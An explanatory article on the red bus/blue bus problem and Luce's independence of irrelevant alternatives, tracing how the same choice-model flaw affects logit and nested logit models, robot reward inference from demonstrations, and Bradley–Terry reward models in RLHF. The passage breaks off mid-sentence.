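# The red bus/blue bus problem and Bradley–Terry models of human feedback

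## What does independence of irrelevant alternatives say, and why do the two buses break it?

The red bus/blue bus problem is a counterexample to a widely used formula in the theory of choice. Economists and psychologists use the formula to estimate the probability that a person picks each of several options, but it gives implausible answers when two of the options are nearly identical. A commuter might be as likely to drive as to ride the city's blue bus. If the bus company adds a red bus on the same route at the same times, the commuter has no new reason to leave the car at home, yet the formula lowers the probability of driving from one half to one third. The objection dates from 1960, and it now concerns engineers too, because the methods by which robots and chatbots learn from human choices rest on the same family of models.

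The red bus/blue bus problem arises from an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Several conditions share that name. The one that matters here comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who built a theory of choice on it in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*.

### Constant odds and the logit model

Call the options open to a person on one occasion the choice set, or menu, and write P(x | A) for the probability that the person picks x from the choice set A. Luce's condition is that for any two options x and y, and any two choice sets A and B that contain them both,

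P(x | A) / P(y | A) = P(x | B) / P(y | B).

Suppose a customer picks tea twice as often as coffee when the café sells nothing else. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, tea must remain twice as likely as coffee if the café starts to sell juice. Juice can take any share of the customer's choices, but it must take that share from tea and coffee in proportion to their original shares.

A simple formula follows from this. Assume that every option has some chance of being the one picked, choose any option r as a yardstick, and let v(x) be the odds of x against r when the two stand alone. By Luce's condition the same odds hold in every larger choice set, so P(x | A) = v(x) · P(r | A) whenever A contains r. The probabilities in A must sum to one, which fixes P(r | A) at one divided by the sum of all the values, and therefore

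P(x | A) = v(x) / Σ v(y), with the sum running over every y in A.

If A does not contain r, we can add r, apply the formula, and then remove r, because removing it does not change the ratios among the other options' probabilities. The formula is the Luce rule, which says that each option's probability is its value divided by the sum of the values of all the options on the menu. Conversely, the Luce rule implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the odds of x against y are always v(x)/v(y), whatever else is on the menu. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) point out in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* that two sets of values give the same probabilities exactly when one is a multiple of the other.

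The logit model is the Luce rule with each value written as the exponential of a utility, v(x) = exp(u(x)). A utility can be any number, positive or negative, and adding the same constant to all utilities leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Computer scientists call this formula softmax.

Economists usually reach it from a different starting point, the random utility model. Here a person always takes the option with the highest utility, but utility has a fixed part V(x) and a random part ε(x), which stands for everything the researcher cannot see. Let the random parts be independent of one another, and let each follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a draw below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Option x wins if every rival's random part falls short of V(x) − V(y) + ε(x). Fix ε(x) at some number t. Because the draws are independent, the probability that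 all the rivals fall short is the product of their separate probabilities, and averaging that product over t gives

P(x | A) = ∫ e^(−t) · exp(−S·e^(−t)) dt = 1/S, where S = Σ exp(V(y) − V(x)).

Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by exp(V(x)) gives the logit formula. Textbooks tend to credit the derivation to the economist Daniel McFadden, though Gul and colleagues also trace it to Holman and Marley, whose version Luce and Suppes reported in 1965. With three or more options, the Gumbel is the only distribution of independent noise that reproduces Luce's rule, but other distributions work equally well for pairs.

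### Two options at a time

For a choice between just two options, the logit model becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each item has a score s, and

P(A beats B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)).

Dividing the probability that A beats B by the probability that B beats A and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds that A beats B, which equal the difference between their scores, s_A − s_B.

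Log-odds therefore add along a chain. Since s_A − s_C equals (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C), the odds of A over B and of B over C determine the odds of A over C, even if no one has compared A and C directly. If people prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1 and B to C at odds of 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C at odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time.

That is a substantive restriction, since real preferences need not satisfy it. *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2024) states it as the "product rule", which says that the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A have the same product as the probabilities that B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. With the odds above, both products are 1/14. A theorem of Luce and Suppes shows that pair probabilities obey the product rule if and only if some set of positive values generates them through the two-option Luce formula. The chain property is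 therefore equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model.

### The buses, and the recordings that came before them

The transport researcher Bierlaire works through the bus example using random utility in the lecture slides *Nested logit*. Car and bus take the same time T, and travel time is the only thing in the fixed part of utility, so both options have the fixed utility βT, where β is the weight on time. Logit gives each a probability of 1/2. If the buses are then divided into red and blue, all three options have fixed utility βT, and logit gives each a probability of 1/3. The difference in colour alone raises public transport's share from 50% to about 67%. With nine colours of bus, the car's share would fall to a tenth.

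Intuitively, people should choose the car with probability 1/2 and each bus with probability 1/4. The odds of the car against the blue bus then change from 1 to 1 when only the blue bus runs to 2 to 1 when both buses run, which Luce's condition forbids. No choice of utilities can fix this, because if each option wins half the time in every pair, all three values must be equal, and the model then gives each option a probability of 1/3.

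The example grew out of the economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. Debreu wrote about gramophone records. A listener choosing between recordings of Debussy's quartet and Beethoven's eighth symphony picks the Debussy with probability 3/5. The shop then adds a second recording of the symphony, by the same orchestra under a different conductor, which the listener likes just as well as the first. Under Luce's model, the three recordings must have values in the ratio 3 : 2 : 2, so the listener must now pick Debussy with probability 3/7. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) quotes this figure from Debreu's passage. The probability of picking Beethoven rises from 2/5 to 4/7, so adding a second version of the symphony switches the listener's preference from Debussy to Beethoven.

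This result is stronger than the one with the buses, because the composer more likely to be chosen changes, not just the size of the shares. The bus version is nonetheless better known. Blavatskyy notes that Debreu's original example concerned music, but it remains unclear who first used buses. The details still vary. Gul and colleagues, for example, use a yellow bus, a red bus and a train.

Debreu's example was a thought experiment. Later experiments found systematic violations of the Luce rule. Gul and colleagues write that his example anticipated the best known of these violations, which the psychologist Amos Tversky called the similarity effect.

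### Where the derivation goes wrong

The Gumbel derivation multiplied the rivals' probabilities together, which is valid only if the random parts of utility are independent. According to Bierlaire, when travel time is the only measured attribute, the random part contains fare, frequency of service, comfort and convenience. The red bus and the blue bus share all of these, so their random parts are not independent. On a morning when the commuter wants to avoid a crowded bus, for example, the random part is low for both.

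Assuming independence makes a logit model overstate the value of adding a second bus, by an amount we can calculate. In this model, the expected utility of the best option in a group is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the fixed utilities. This equals βT for one bus and βT + ln 2 for two, a gain of about 0.69. The gain arises because the better of two independent draws of the random part tends to be higher than either draw alone. This is right when the options are unrelated, since a second restaurant on the street does raise the chance that one of them suits tonight's mood. But a second bus that differs only in color adds no such benefit. If the two buses always drew the same random part, the better of the two would be no better than either alone.

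Pooling the choices of people with different tastes is enough to violate Luce's condition, even if each person is consistent. For example, fifty of a hundred commuters might always drive while the other fifty always take whichever bus arrives first. Before the red bus appears, the car and the blue bus each have a 50% share. Afterwards, the car still has 50% and each bus has 25%. These shares violate the condition because commuters who like one bus also like the other, so the red bus draws riders only from the blue one.

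### Why not count the two buses as one?

When the two buses differ only in paint, the commuter has just two options, the car and the bus, and the modeller made a mistake by listing the bus twice. If the modeller merges the buses before applying logit, the car's probability stays at one half.

The difficulty is that someone has to decide in advance which options count as the same. Gul and colleagues argue that inspecting the objects cannot settle this, because it depends on how the person groups them, and the only evidence for that is the person's choices. A traveller who cares about colour, for example, may group a red bus with a red train rather than with a blue bus. They therefore define two options, or two groups of options, as duplicates if swapping one for the other does not change the probability of choosing any other option. Applying this definition requires choice data from many different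 menus, and anyone with that data would already know most of what the model was supposed to predict.

In some cases, merging options cannot fix the problem. In one of their examples, three airlines serve two destinations. Airline r flies to both, s flies only to the first, and t flies only to the second. The traveller is equally drawn to the two destinations and does not care which airline provides the flight. Offered r and s, the traveller picks r with probability 3/4, because r is the only option for the second destination and is chosen half the time for the first. The same holds for r and t. When all three are offered, r shares each destination with one rival, so its probability is 1/2, but the Luce rule, fitted to the two pairs, gives 3/5. Together s and t duplicate r, but no two of the airlines duplicate each other, so merging any pair would misdescribe the choice.

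Gul and colleagues propose solving this problem by applying Luce's rule to the options' attributes instead of the options themselves. A person first picks an attribute, with probability proportional to its value, and then picks among the options that have it. Suppose there are three identical buses and a train, and that being a bus has value 3 and being a train has value 2. Given one bus and the train, the person picks the bus 60% of the time. Given all three buses and the train, they still pick the train 40% of the time, and each bus 20%. Under the ordinary Luce rule, the train's share would fall to 2/11, or 18%.

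In Tversky's elimination by aspects, from 1972, the chooser selects an aspect with probability proportional to its weight, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option is left. If the aspects only the car has and those the buses share carry equal weight, the car is chosen half the time and the buses split the other half.

### The nested logit model

Many near-copies are only partly alike. Two bus lines may have the same fare and comfort but stop on different streets, so a model will be wrong whether it merges them or treats them as unrelated. The nested logit model has a parameter that allows for degrees of similarity in between. *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (McFadden, 1978) relaxed the independence assumption so that a model of where people live could allow for perceived similarity between homes, with a logit model governing the choice between groups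 of similar alternatives.

In the bus example, the buses form one group, or nest, and the car stands alone. Within the nest, the commuter chooses by a logit model in which every utility has been divided by a number λ between 0 and 1. The nest then competes with the car through an ordinary logit model, and its utility at that level is the expected utility of its best member:

V(bus) = λ · ln( exp(V(blue)/λ) + exp(V(red)/λ) ).

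With all fixed utilities equal to βT, this simplifies to βT + λ ln 2. The bonus for having a second bus, which was ln 2 under plain logit, has shrunk by the factor λ. Putting the result into the upper-level logit gives

P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^λ).

At λ = 1 the model is plain logit. As λ approaches 0, the random parts of the two buses become identical and the car returns to one half. Bierlaire also gives the correlation between the utilities of two options in the same nest, which is 1 − λ², so the dial has a direct reading:

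| λ | Correlation between the two buses | P(car) | P(each bus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| near 0 | near 1 | near 0.50 | near 0.25 |

Adding a second bus noticeably reduces the car's share even when the two buses' utilities correlate at 0.75. Some of this reduction is appropriate, because options that differ slightly offer slightly more choice.

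λ has to be estimated from data. Bierlaire uses 2,544 choices among three flight itineraries: a non-stop flight, a one-stop flight on a single airline, and a one-stop flight with a change of airline. The nested model groups the two one-stop itineraries. Estimating all the parameters at once gives a λ of about 0.55, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.70. A likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much better the nested model fits, strongly rejects plain logit. The test statistic is 35.9 even with a less efficient two-step estimate, well above the 3.84 needed to reject logit at the usual 5% level.

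Nested logit relaxes Luce's condition only in part. The odds between the red and the blue bus still do not depend on what else is available, and a tram in its own nest would draw riders from the car and the buses in proportion to their existing shares. The modeller must also choose the nests, and the basic model allows each option only one. It therefore cannot represent the airline that serves both destinations, which should share a separate nest with each of its rivals.

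### Arrow's condition of the same name

The economist Kenneth Arrow used the phrase "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a condition on group rankings. He asked how a society could combine many people's rankings into one, and required that the group's ranking of x against y depend only on how each member ranks x against y, regardless of where they place z. This condition doesn't involve probabilities. It is a standard that someone designing a voting rule can adopt or give up. Luce's condition, by contrast, is a factual claim about how often a chooser picks one thing over another, so observation can refute it.

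Part of the confusion goes back to Luce, who likened the choice axiom to Arrow's principle. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) cites both this comparison and Paramesh Ray's 1973 judgment that Luce's condition falls "in a different category altogether". The paper then proves that Luce's axiom is linked to a version of Arrow's principle that concerns one person's choices rather than the combining of votes. Under this version, called the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who has picked x over an available y cannot later reject x in favour of y when both are on offer. Luce's axiom holds exactly when a person's choices can be described as a two-step process. The person first narrows the menu by a non-random rule that obeys the weak axiom, then picks at random from what is left, with probabilities that obey a consistency rule for conditional probabilities.

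Near-copies can also make a voting method violate Arrow's condition, though by a different mechanism. Suppose a hundred residents vote on whether the city should fund a road or a blue bus, and the bus wins 55 to 45. If a red bus is added to the ballot and the bus supporters split 28 to 27, the road wins with 45 votes. No resident has changed their mind about the road against the blue bus, so the violation comes from counting only first choices. Deciding each pair by majority would keep the blue bus ahead of the road, 55 to 45. But with three or more options, majority preferences can form a cycle, and Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining rankings satisfies the condition together with a few other modest requirements unless it makes one voter a dictator.

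## What goes wrong when a robot treats similar trajectories as separate options?

Roboticists use the logit model to infer people's preferences from their behavior. For example, someone might guide a robot arm as it carries a mug across a table, and the robot must work out whether the person cares more about keeping the mug low or keeping it away from a laptop. Each option is a trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions. The choice set contains the infinitely many trajectories the person could have chosen, and nearly all of them have near-copies.

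### The Boltzmann-rational model

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the exponential rule the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to earn reward. Applied to human behaviour, it is the Boltzmann-rational model, which gives a trajectory ξ the probability

P(ξ) = exp(β·R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β·R(ξ′)), with the sum running over every trajectory ξ′ in the choice set.

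R(ξ) is the reward of the trajectory, often a weighted sum of features such as distance from the laptop. The number β measures how reliably the person picks trajectories with high reward. At β = 0 all trajectories are equally likely, and as β grows the best ones have nearly all the probability. To learn from a demonstration, the robot starts with a range of candidate reward functions and uses Bayes' rule to shift belief towards those that make the demonstration more probable.

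This is the Luce rule with trajectories as the options, so it has the same problem with copies as the red bus/blue bus model. If a region contains n trajectories with the same reward R, their combined probability is proportional to n·exp(βR), which equals exp(βR + ln n). The region is therefore as likely to be chosen as a single trajectory with reward R + (ln n)/β.

That matters because some regions contain many more trajectories than others. An arm can cross an open table in many ways but pass through a narrow gap in only a few. Shifting the elbow by a millimetre produces a new trajectory that an onlooker could not tell from the old one. In a continuous space, the sum becomes an integral. Engineers often approximate it with a finite sample of trajectories, and then how crowded each region is also depends on how they drew the sample.

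*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a person walking around an obstacle. With one path on the left and an equally good one on the right, the model gives each a probability of 1/2. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand path cuts the probability of going left to 1/4. Changing β cannot help, because all four paths have the same reward.

### How LESS discounts similar trajectories

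Their alternative, LESS (short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), starts from the attribute rule of Gul and colleagues, in which a person first picks an attribute and then picks among the options that have it. In full, the rule gives option s in choice set A the probability

P(s | A) = Σ [w(x) / W(A)] · [η(x, s) / η(x, A)], where the sum is over every attribute x that s has.

Here w(x) is the value of attribute x, and W(A) is the total value of the attributes present in the choice set. The whole number η(x, s) measures how strongly option s has attribute x, and η(x, A) is the sum of these numbers over the options in the choice set.

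To apply this to trajectories, we describe each one by a feature vector φ(ξ), a list of numbers such as its distances from the table and the laptop. We treat the whole vector as the trajectory's only attribute, so the sum has a single term, and set that attribute's value to exp(R(φ(ξ))), with β absorbed into R. A trajectory's probability is then the probability of its feature vector divided by the number of trajectories that share it. If the three paths on the right have identical features, there are only two attributes to choose between, so the left path gets 1/2 and each of the right paths gets 1/6.

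In a continuous space, however, two trajectories almost never have exactly the same features. Every count would be one, and the formula would turn back into the Boltzmann model. LESS therefore replaces the count with a similarity function s(φ, φ′), which is highest for identical features and falls off smoothly as they move apart. The total value of the attributes is the same for every trajectory, so we can drop it and rescale the probabilities at the end:

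p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(φ(ξ))) / ∫ s(φ(ξ), φ(ξ′)) dξ′.

The denominator measures the density of other trajectories around ξ in feature space. Dividing by it is the same as subtracting its logarithm from the reward, which cancels the ln n bonus for crowded regions.

Partial similarity gives results in between. Suppose each pair of right-hand paths has similarity s, where identical paths have similarity 1, and none of them resembles the left path. The probability of going left is then (1 + 2s)/(4 + 2s), which rises from 1/4 at s = 0 to 2/5 at s = 1/2 and 1/2 at s = 1.

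The result depends on the width of the similarity function, meaning how far apart two feature vectors can be and still count as similar. The model returns to the Boltzmann prediction of 1/4 if the function is so narrow that each trajectory resembles only itself, or so wide that all trajectories resemble one another equally. The denominator is a kernel density estimate, so a modeller can set the width as for any such estimate, for example by choosing the width that gives the highest likelihood to trajectories held out of the fit.

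Gul and colleagues prove that every attribute rule is a random utility model, in which a new option can never make an existing one more likely. LESS loses this guarantee by making similarity a matter of degree. Suppose three paths are equally good, with one far from the other two, and a fourth path opens midway between those two. With a bell-shaped similarity function that gives the new path a similarity of 0.7 to each neighbour, the probability of the faraway path rises from 38% to 41%, because the neighbours' combined weight falls by more than the weight of the new path.

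Transport researchers faced the same difficulty earlier, because routes through a city overlap. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, list path-size corrections among the standard responses. These add a term to a route's utility that depends on how much of the route other routes share. In a common version, the term is the logarithm of an average along the route, in which each stretch of road counts as one divided by the number of routes that use it. Suppose a driver has three equally good routes, a motorway and two town routes that share 80% of their length. The average is 1 for the motorway and 0.6 for each town route, so the motorway's probability is 1/2.2, or 45%, instead of 33% under plain logit. LESS makes the same kind of correction but measures overlap by features instead of shared road.

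### What people chose

*LESS is More* includes a user study of the left-or-right choice. The researchers recruited 80 people and excluded three. Of the 37 in the test condition, 41% went left. The Boltzmann model had predicted 23%, and LESS had predicted 47.5%.

Both predictions are consistent with a baseline in which 47.5% of people go left when there is one path on each side. With three equal paths on the right, the Luce rule lowers that share to 0.475/(0.475 + 3 × 0.525), or 23%, while treating the three paths as one option leaves it at 47.5%.

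The study favours LESS, but less firmly than it appears from the percentages. The 41% share is 15 of 37 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 57%. This interval includes the LESS prediction and narrowly excludes the Boltzmann one. But the baseline is also uncertain. If it came from the other 40 participants (19 of 40 is 47.5%), the result is only about 1.8 standard errors from the Boltzmann prediction, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

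The shortfall from 47.5% to 41% could be due to chance. It could also mean that people saw the three paths as similar but not identical, or that some of them answered carelessly. If a quarter of participants had picked a path at random, that would be enough to explain the shortfall.

### Learning too little and too much

The same crowding distorts what a robot learns from demonstrations. Suppose the robot is trying to infer whether a person prefers the right or the left. Under either hypothesis, each path on the preferred side has an exponentiated reward of 3, and each path on the other side has an exponentiated reward of 1.

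With three paths on the right and one on the left, the normalising sum is 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 if the person prefers the right, and 3 × 1 + 3 = 6 if the person prefers the left. A demonstration of one particular right-hand path has probability 3/10 if the person prefers the right and 1/6 if they prefer the left, so it favours a preference for the right by 1.8 to 1. A demonstration of the left path has probability 1/10 if the person prefers the right and 3/6 if they prefer the left, so it favours a preference for the left by 5 to 1.

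If the right-hand paths have identical features, LESS gives odds of 3 to 1 for either demonstration, no matter how many of those paths there are. The table shows how the Boltzmann odds change as more right-hand paths are added.

| Paths on the right | Odds from a right-hand demonstration | Odds from a left-hand demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 3 | 1.8 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 30 | 1.1 to 1 | 8.3 to 1 |

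Under the Boltzmann model, someone with no preference would usually go right because most of the paths are there. A robot using the model therefore learns almost nothing when the person goes right, and far too much when the person goes left.

Under Bayes' rule, a demonstration favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis. A demonstration from a sparse region is therefore not more informative just because it is rare, since it may be equally rare under both hypotheses. The distortion comes from the normalising sums, which give extra weight to whatever each hypothesis implies about the region crowded with similar trajectories.

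The pattern therefore has exceptions. Suppose the robot is deciding whether the person wants to avoid a table or take the shortest path. The left path and the three right-hand paths all avoid the table, and a fifth, shorter path crosses it. With exponentiated rewards of 3 and 1 as before, a demonstration of the left path favours avoiding the table by 1.6 to 1 under the Boltzmann model and 2.1 to 1 under LESS. The Boltzmann robot learns too little from this demonstration, even though the left path is in a sparse region, because the hypothesis that the demonstration supports also favours the paths in the crowded region.

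### Simulated people and a real robot arm

Bobu and colleagues tested inference in simulation, where they knew the true reward, using eight reward settings and 150 random seeds. Some of the simulated people chose by the Boltzmann model and others by LESS. For both kinds of people, inference worked better when it assumed the model they actually used. Because the people were simulated, these results don't show which model real people resemble.

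Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to give demonstrations to a robot arm with seven joints. LESS recovered the intended reward more accurately than the Boltzmann model when the robot learned from only a few demonstrations, but the Boltzmann model did better when the researchers pooled all the demonstrations.

This reversal counts against LESS, because if a model describes people correctly, its advantage should tend to hold or grow with more data, as chance errors average out and systematic ones remain. With 12 people, both the reversal and LESS's lead on small samples may be due to chance, so the study gives only weak support for preferring LESS on a real robot.

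### When more paths deserve more probability

LESS fits a person who decides roughly what kind of trajectory they want and is then happy with any of that kind. But if someone stumbles at random into one of four exits, one on the left and three on the right, they end up on the right three times out of four, so counting each path separately gives the correct answer.

The Boltzmann model can be interpreted this way. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) note that the model's distribution over trajectories is that of a person following a single random policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. At every step the person tends to choose better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones, and the choice depends only on the current state.

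Even so, slips justify only part of the Boltzmann prediction. If a person slips and takes a random exit a fraction ε of the time, and otherwise goes left or right equally often, the probability of going left is 1/2 − ε/4. That probability falls to the Boltzmann figure of 1/4 only if every choice is a slip.

The Boltzmann figure is lower because the Boltzmann policy also includes the bonus for extra options that made plain logit overvalue the second bus. Three equally good ways forward are worth (ln 3)/β more than one, so a walker who follows this policy favors going right to have more options later. Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose an action instead of having it imposed.

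Near-copies of a trajectory should not get this bonus, just as the second bus should not. Pitis derives the Boltzmann policy from axioms about how an agent should choose. One of them is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Pitis accepts fails when actions are similar. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, a 2020 paper on route choice, corrects for overlapping routes by assuming nearly the opposite, that travellers dislike having many options at a junction.

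People's errors may also be consistent rather than random. Laidlaw and Dragan describe a commuter who takes route A four days in a row even though route B is shorter. If the reward is known, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because past actions do not affect its predictions. They instead assume that people choose a whole policy, with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected reward. Observing the commuter then raises the probability of policies that take route A.

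In Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together, their model predicts human actions far better than the Boltzmann model does and roughly matches a model trained on much more human data. It addresses repeated mistakes but does not remove the problem of counting, because policies also form a continuous space, and a probability distribution over them depends on how much initial weight each region receives.

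Transport researchers have relaxed the step-by-step model more directly. According to Tran and colleagues, the version used for route choice follows the same equations, under suitable assumptions, as a standard method for inferring rewards from behaviour. A nested form lets the amount of randomness vary between road links, so a new road can draw more traffic from some routes than from others.

### Who decides which trajectories are similar?

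LESS needs a list of features, and its predictions can change greatly depending on which features are listed. In the obstacle example, suppose the only feature is distance from the obstacle, and all four paths keep the same distance. LESS then treats all four paths as identical, and the left path's probability falls back to 1/4. LESS gives the left path 1/2 only if the features record which side a path takes. The person has no preference between the sides, so the list may need features that affect similarity but not reward.

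The predictions of LESS also depend on how a feature is scaled. When rewards are equal and the similarity function is narrow, LESS spreads probability roughly evenly over the feature values that trajectories can have. If the feature is the height of a robot's hand, from zero to one metre, the hand is above half a metre with probability 1/2. If the modeller uses the square of the height instead, the probability is 3/4.

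One response is to ask people which behaviours they find similar. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed people three trajectories at a time and asked which two were most alike. They trained a network to place similar trajectories close together, and used its output as the features for learning rewards. In one simulated task, the network reduced each trajectory from 2,037 raw numbers to a compact description. The simulated person in that task cared about only four features.

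The learned features led to more accurate rewards than the alternatives the researchers tested, both in simulation and in a study with real users. The improvement in the user study was statistically significant but much smaller than in simulation. The researchers say this is partly because robot motions are hard to judge on a screen. Some participants also struggled to weigh one feature against another, so their judgements of similarity may have reflected their preferences.

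SIRL does not use these judgements to discount near-copies, and doing so could erase the distinction between left and right that LESS relies on. SIRL is designed to capture the features that matter to people, so someone who does not care about left or right might call the two routes alike. Tran and colleagues describe a related problem in travel models, where a learned representation can improve predictions without revealing why two routes' utilities are correlated. They therefore recommend testing how people substitute one option for another.

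### Options the person never considered

Better features do not help if the robot is wrong about what the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging. As with near-copies, the error comes from the normalising sum, which here includes an option not in the shopper's choice set.

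Freedman and colleagues simulated robots that were wrong about a person's choice set, using small grid worlds containing lava and a goal. The median loss of reward was zero for every type of error they studied. They also prove that the average loss is zero if the person would give the same demonstration from either choice set, and if the robot's and the person's sets are equally likely to be swapped. Errors from near-copies may not average out, because a crowded region distorts the sum in the same direction every time.

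The losses were largest when each choice set contained options missing from the other and the robot's set included a better option than any in the person's. In a separate example, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and it inferred a badly wrong reward. LESS could not correct this because the extra route was not a near-copy of anything the person considered. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) deals with a similar mismatch, in which the robot misjudges the set of trajectories a person can demonstrate, and proposes that the robot err towards underestimating that set.

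## Does asking for comparisons in pairs protect a reward model?

A robot has to guess which trajectories a person considered. Chatbot developers avoid that problem because they choose the options themselves. They usually show an annotator a prompt and two answers, and the annotator picks the better one. There is then no third answer that could duplicate one of the others, as the second bus duplicates the first.

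Near-identical responses can still distort what the system learns if developers offer annotators more than two responses at a time, use the language model's own probabilities as the reward, or pool the judgements of annotators who disagree.

### Fitting a reward model and tuning against it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts by training a reward model, a network that gives each answer y a score r(y). Developers assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the probability that an annotator prefers y to z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). They then adjust the network to minimise

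L = −Σ ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), with the sum running over every comparison in the data.

A comparison adds 0.13 to this sum if the winner scores two points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores two points below.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that most answers appear in only one comparison. N/2 comparisons are far too few to estimate a separate score for each of N answers. The reward model instead predicts scores from features of the text, so similar answers tend to get similar scores.

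Developers then tune the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the ideal case, according to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the result is

new probability of y ∝ original probability of y × exp(k·r(y)),

where k is the strength of the tuning. When k is large, a small gap in reward can move a lot of probability. This kind of tuning remains in use: *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, includes a stage that tunes against a ready-made reward model.

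If every menu has only two options, no pair appears on two different menus, so Luce's condition holds trivially, as Pitis notes. The Bradley–Terry model can still be wrong, because it also requires the odds of choosing A over C to equal the odds of choosing A over B times the odds of choosing B over C.

### Longer menus

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, imagine a population in which 60% of people like only type-1 answers and 40% like only type-2 answers. Nobody cares which answer of their preferred type they get. Given one answer of each type, people choose type 1 in 60% of cases, so the fitted reward is higher for type 1 by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

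If we add a second type-1 answer, supporters of type 1 split evenly between the two, so the choice probabilities become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A logit model fits these probabilities exactly by giving type 2 a reward ln(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than that of each type-1 answer. The less popular type then has the higher reward, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Tuning enlarges the error. If the original model writes type-1 answers two-thirds of the time, tuning it with k = 10 raises that share to 99% when the reward is fitted to pairs, but cuts it to 10% when the reward is fitted to menus of three.

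The same thing happens when the menus vary. If all rewards were equal, the logit model would predict that people choose type 1 in proportion to its share of the menu. When people choose it less often than that, the fit lowers its reward. Suppose a language model writes each answer on a menu of three, and produces type 1 with probability q. On menus that include both types, an average of (1 + q)/3 of the answers are type 1. The fit therefore gives type 2 the higher reward whenever fewer than (1 + q)/3 of people prefer type 1. At q = 0.8 this threshold is 60%, and for menus of four it is 66%. For pairs it is always 50%, which is the correct threshold. With longer menus, the more often the language model already writes the popular type, the larger the majority that type needs to get the higher reward.

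Xu and colleagues tested this with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, while GPT-4 gave more detail. They built two training sets of 800 queries each. Each query in the first set offered one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, and each query in the second offered one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, and was instructed to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both sets.

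On 1,000 new pairs, the reward model trained on pairs predicted the choice about 70% of the time. The one trained on menus of four was right less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. This is expected, because three GPT-4 answers sharing 70% of the choices get about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The experiment shows that the error occurs in a real network, but it doesn't show how often the error would arise in practice, since it used one prompt, simulated annotators and a deliberately lopsided menu.

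This work first appeared in 2023, and longer menus are still used. Xu and colleagues suggested converting each choice from a longer menu into several pairs, but warned that this might have its own flaws. Halpern and colleagues report that developers often convert rankings into pairs. Others fit whole rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of logit choices, first of the best answer from the full menu, then of the best of the rest, and so on. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) and *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) both use this model.

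Whether conversion helps depends on what annotators were asked. The table shows the result of each method for the menu with two type-1 answers and one type-2 answer, assuming people rank answers they like equally in random order.

| Annotator gives | Method of fitting | Reward gap in favour of type 1 | Support type 1 needs to come out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite of three | Logit over the menu | −0.29 | 67% |
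| Favourite of three | Pairs: favourite beats each of the others | −0.29 | 67% |
| Full ranking | Plackett–Luce | +0.69 | 44% |
| Full ranking | All three pairs | +0.41 | 50% |

Converting a single choice into pairs changes nothing, because when someone picks one type-1 answer, the data do not record that they also preferred the other type-1 answer to the type-2 one. A full ranking includes that preference, so splitting it into pairs recovers the correct gap. Plackett–Luce overcorrects, because a supporter of type 1 places two answers above the type-2 answer, and the model treats these two successive choices as separate evidence.

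### Using the model's own probabilities as the reward

Some methods skip the reward model. One is inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the range of tastes in a population. It defines the reward of an answer as the logarithm of the probability that the language model gives that answer. Xu and colleagues show that inclusive learning fails even when people compare answers in pairs.

Suppose there are 10 ways to phrase a type-1 answer and M ways to phrase a type-2 answer, and the model gives every phrasing of the same type the same probability. People prefer type 1 in 60% of comparisons, so the fit makes each type-1 phrasing 1.5 times as likely as each type-2 phrasing. The total probability of a type-1 answer is then

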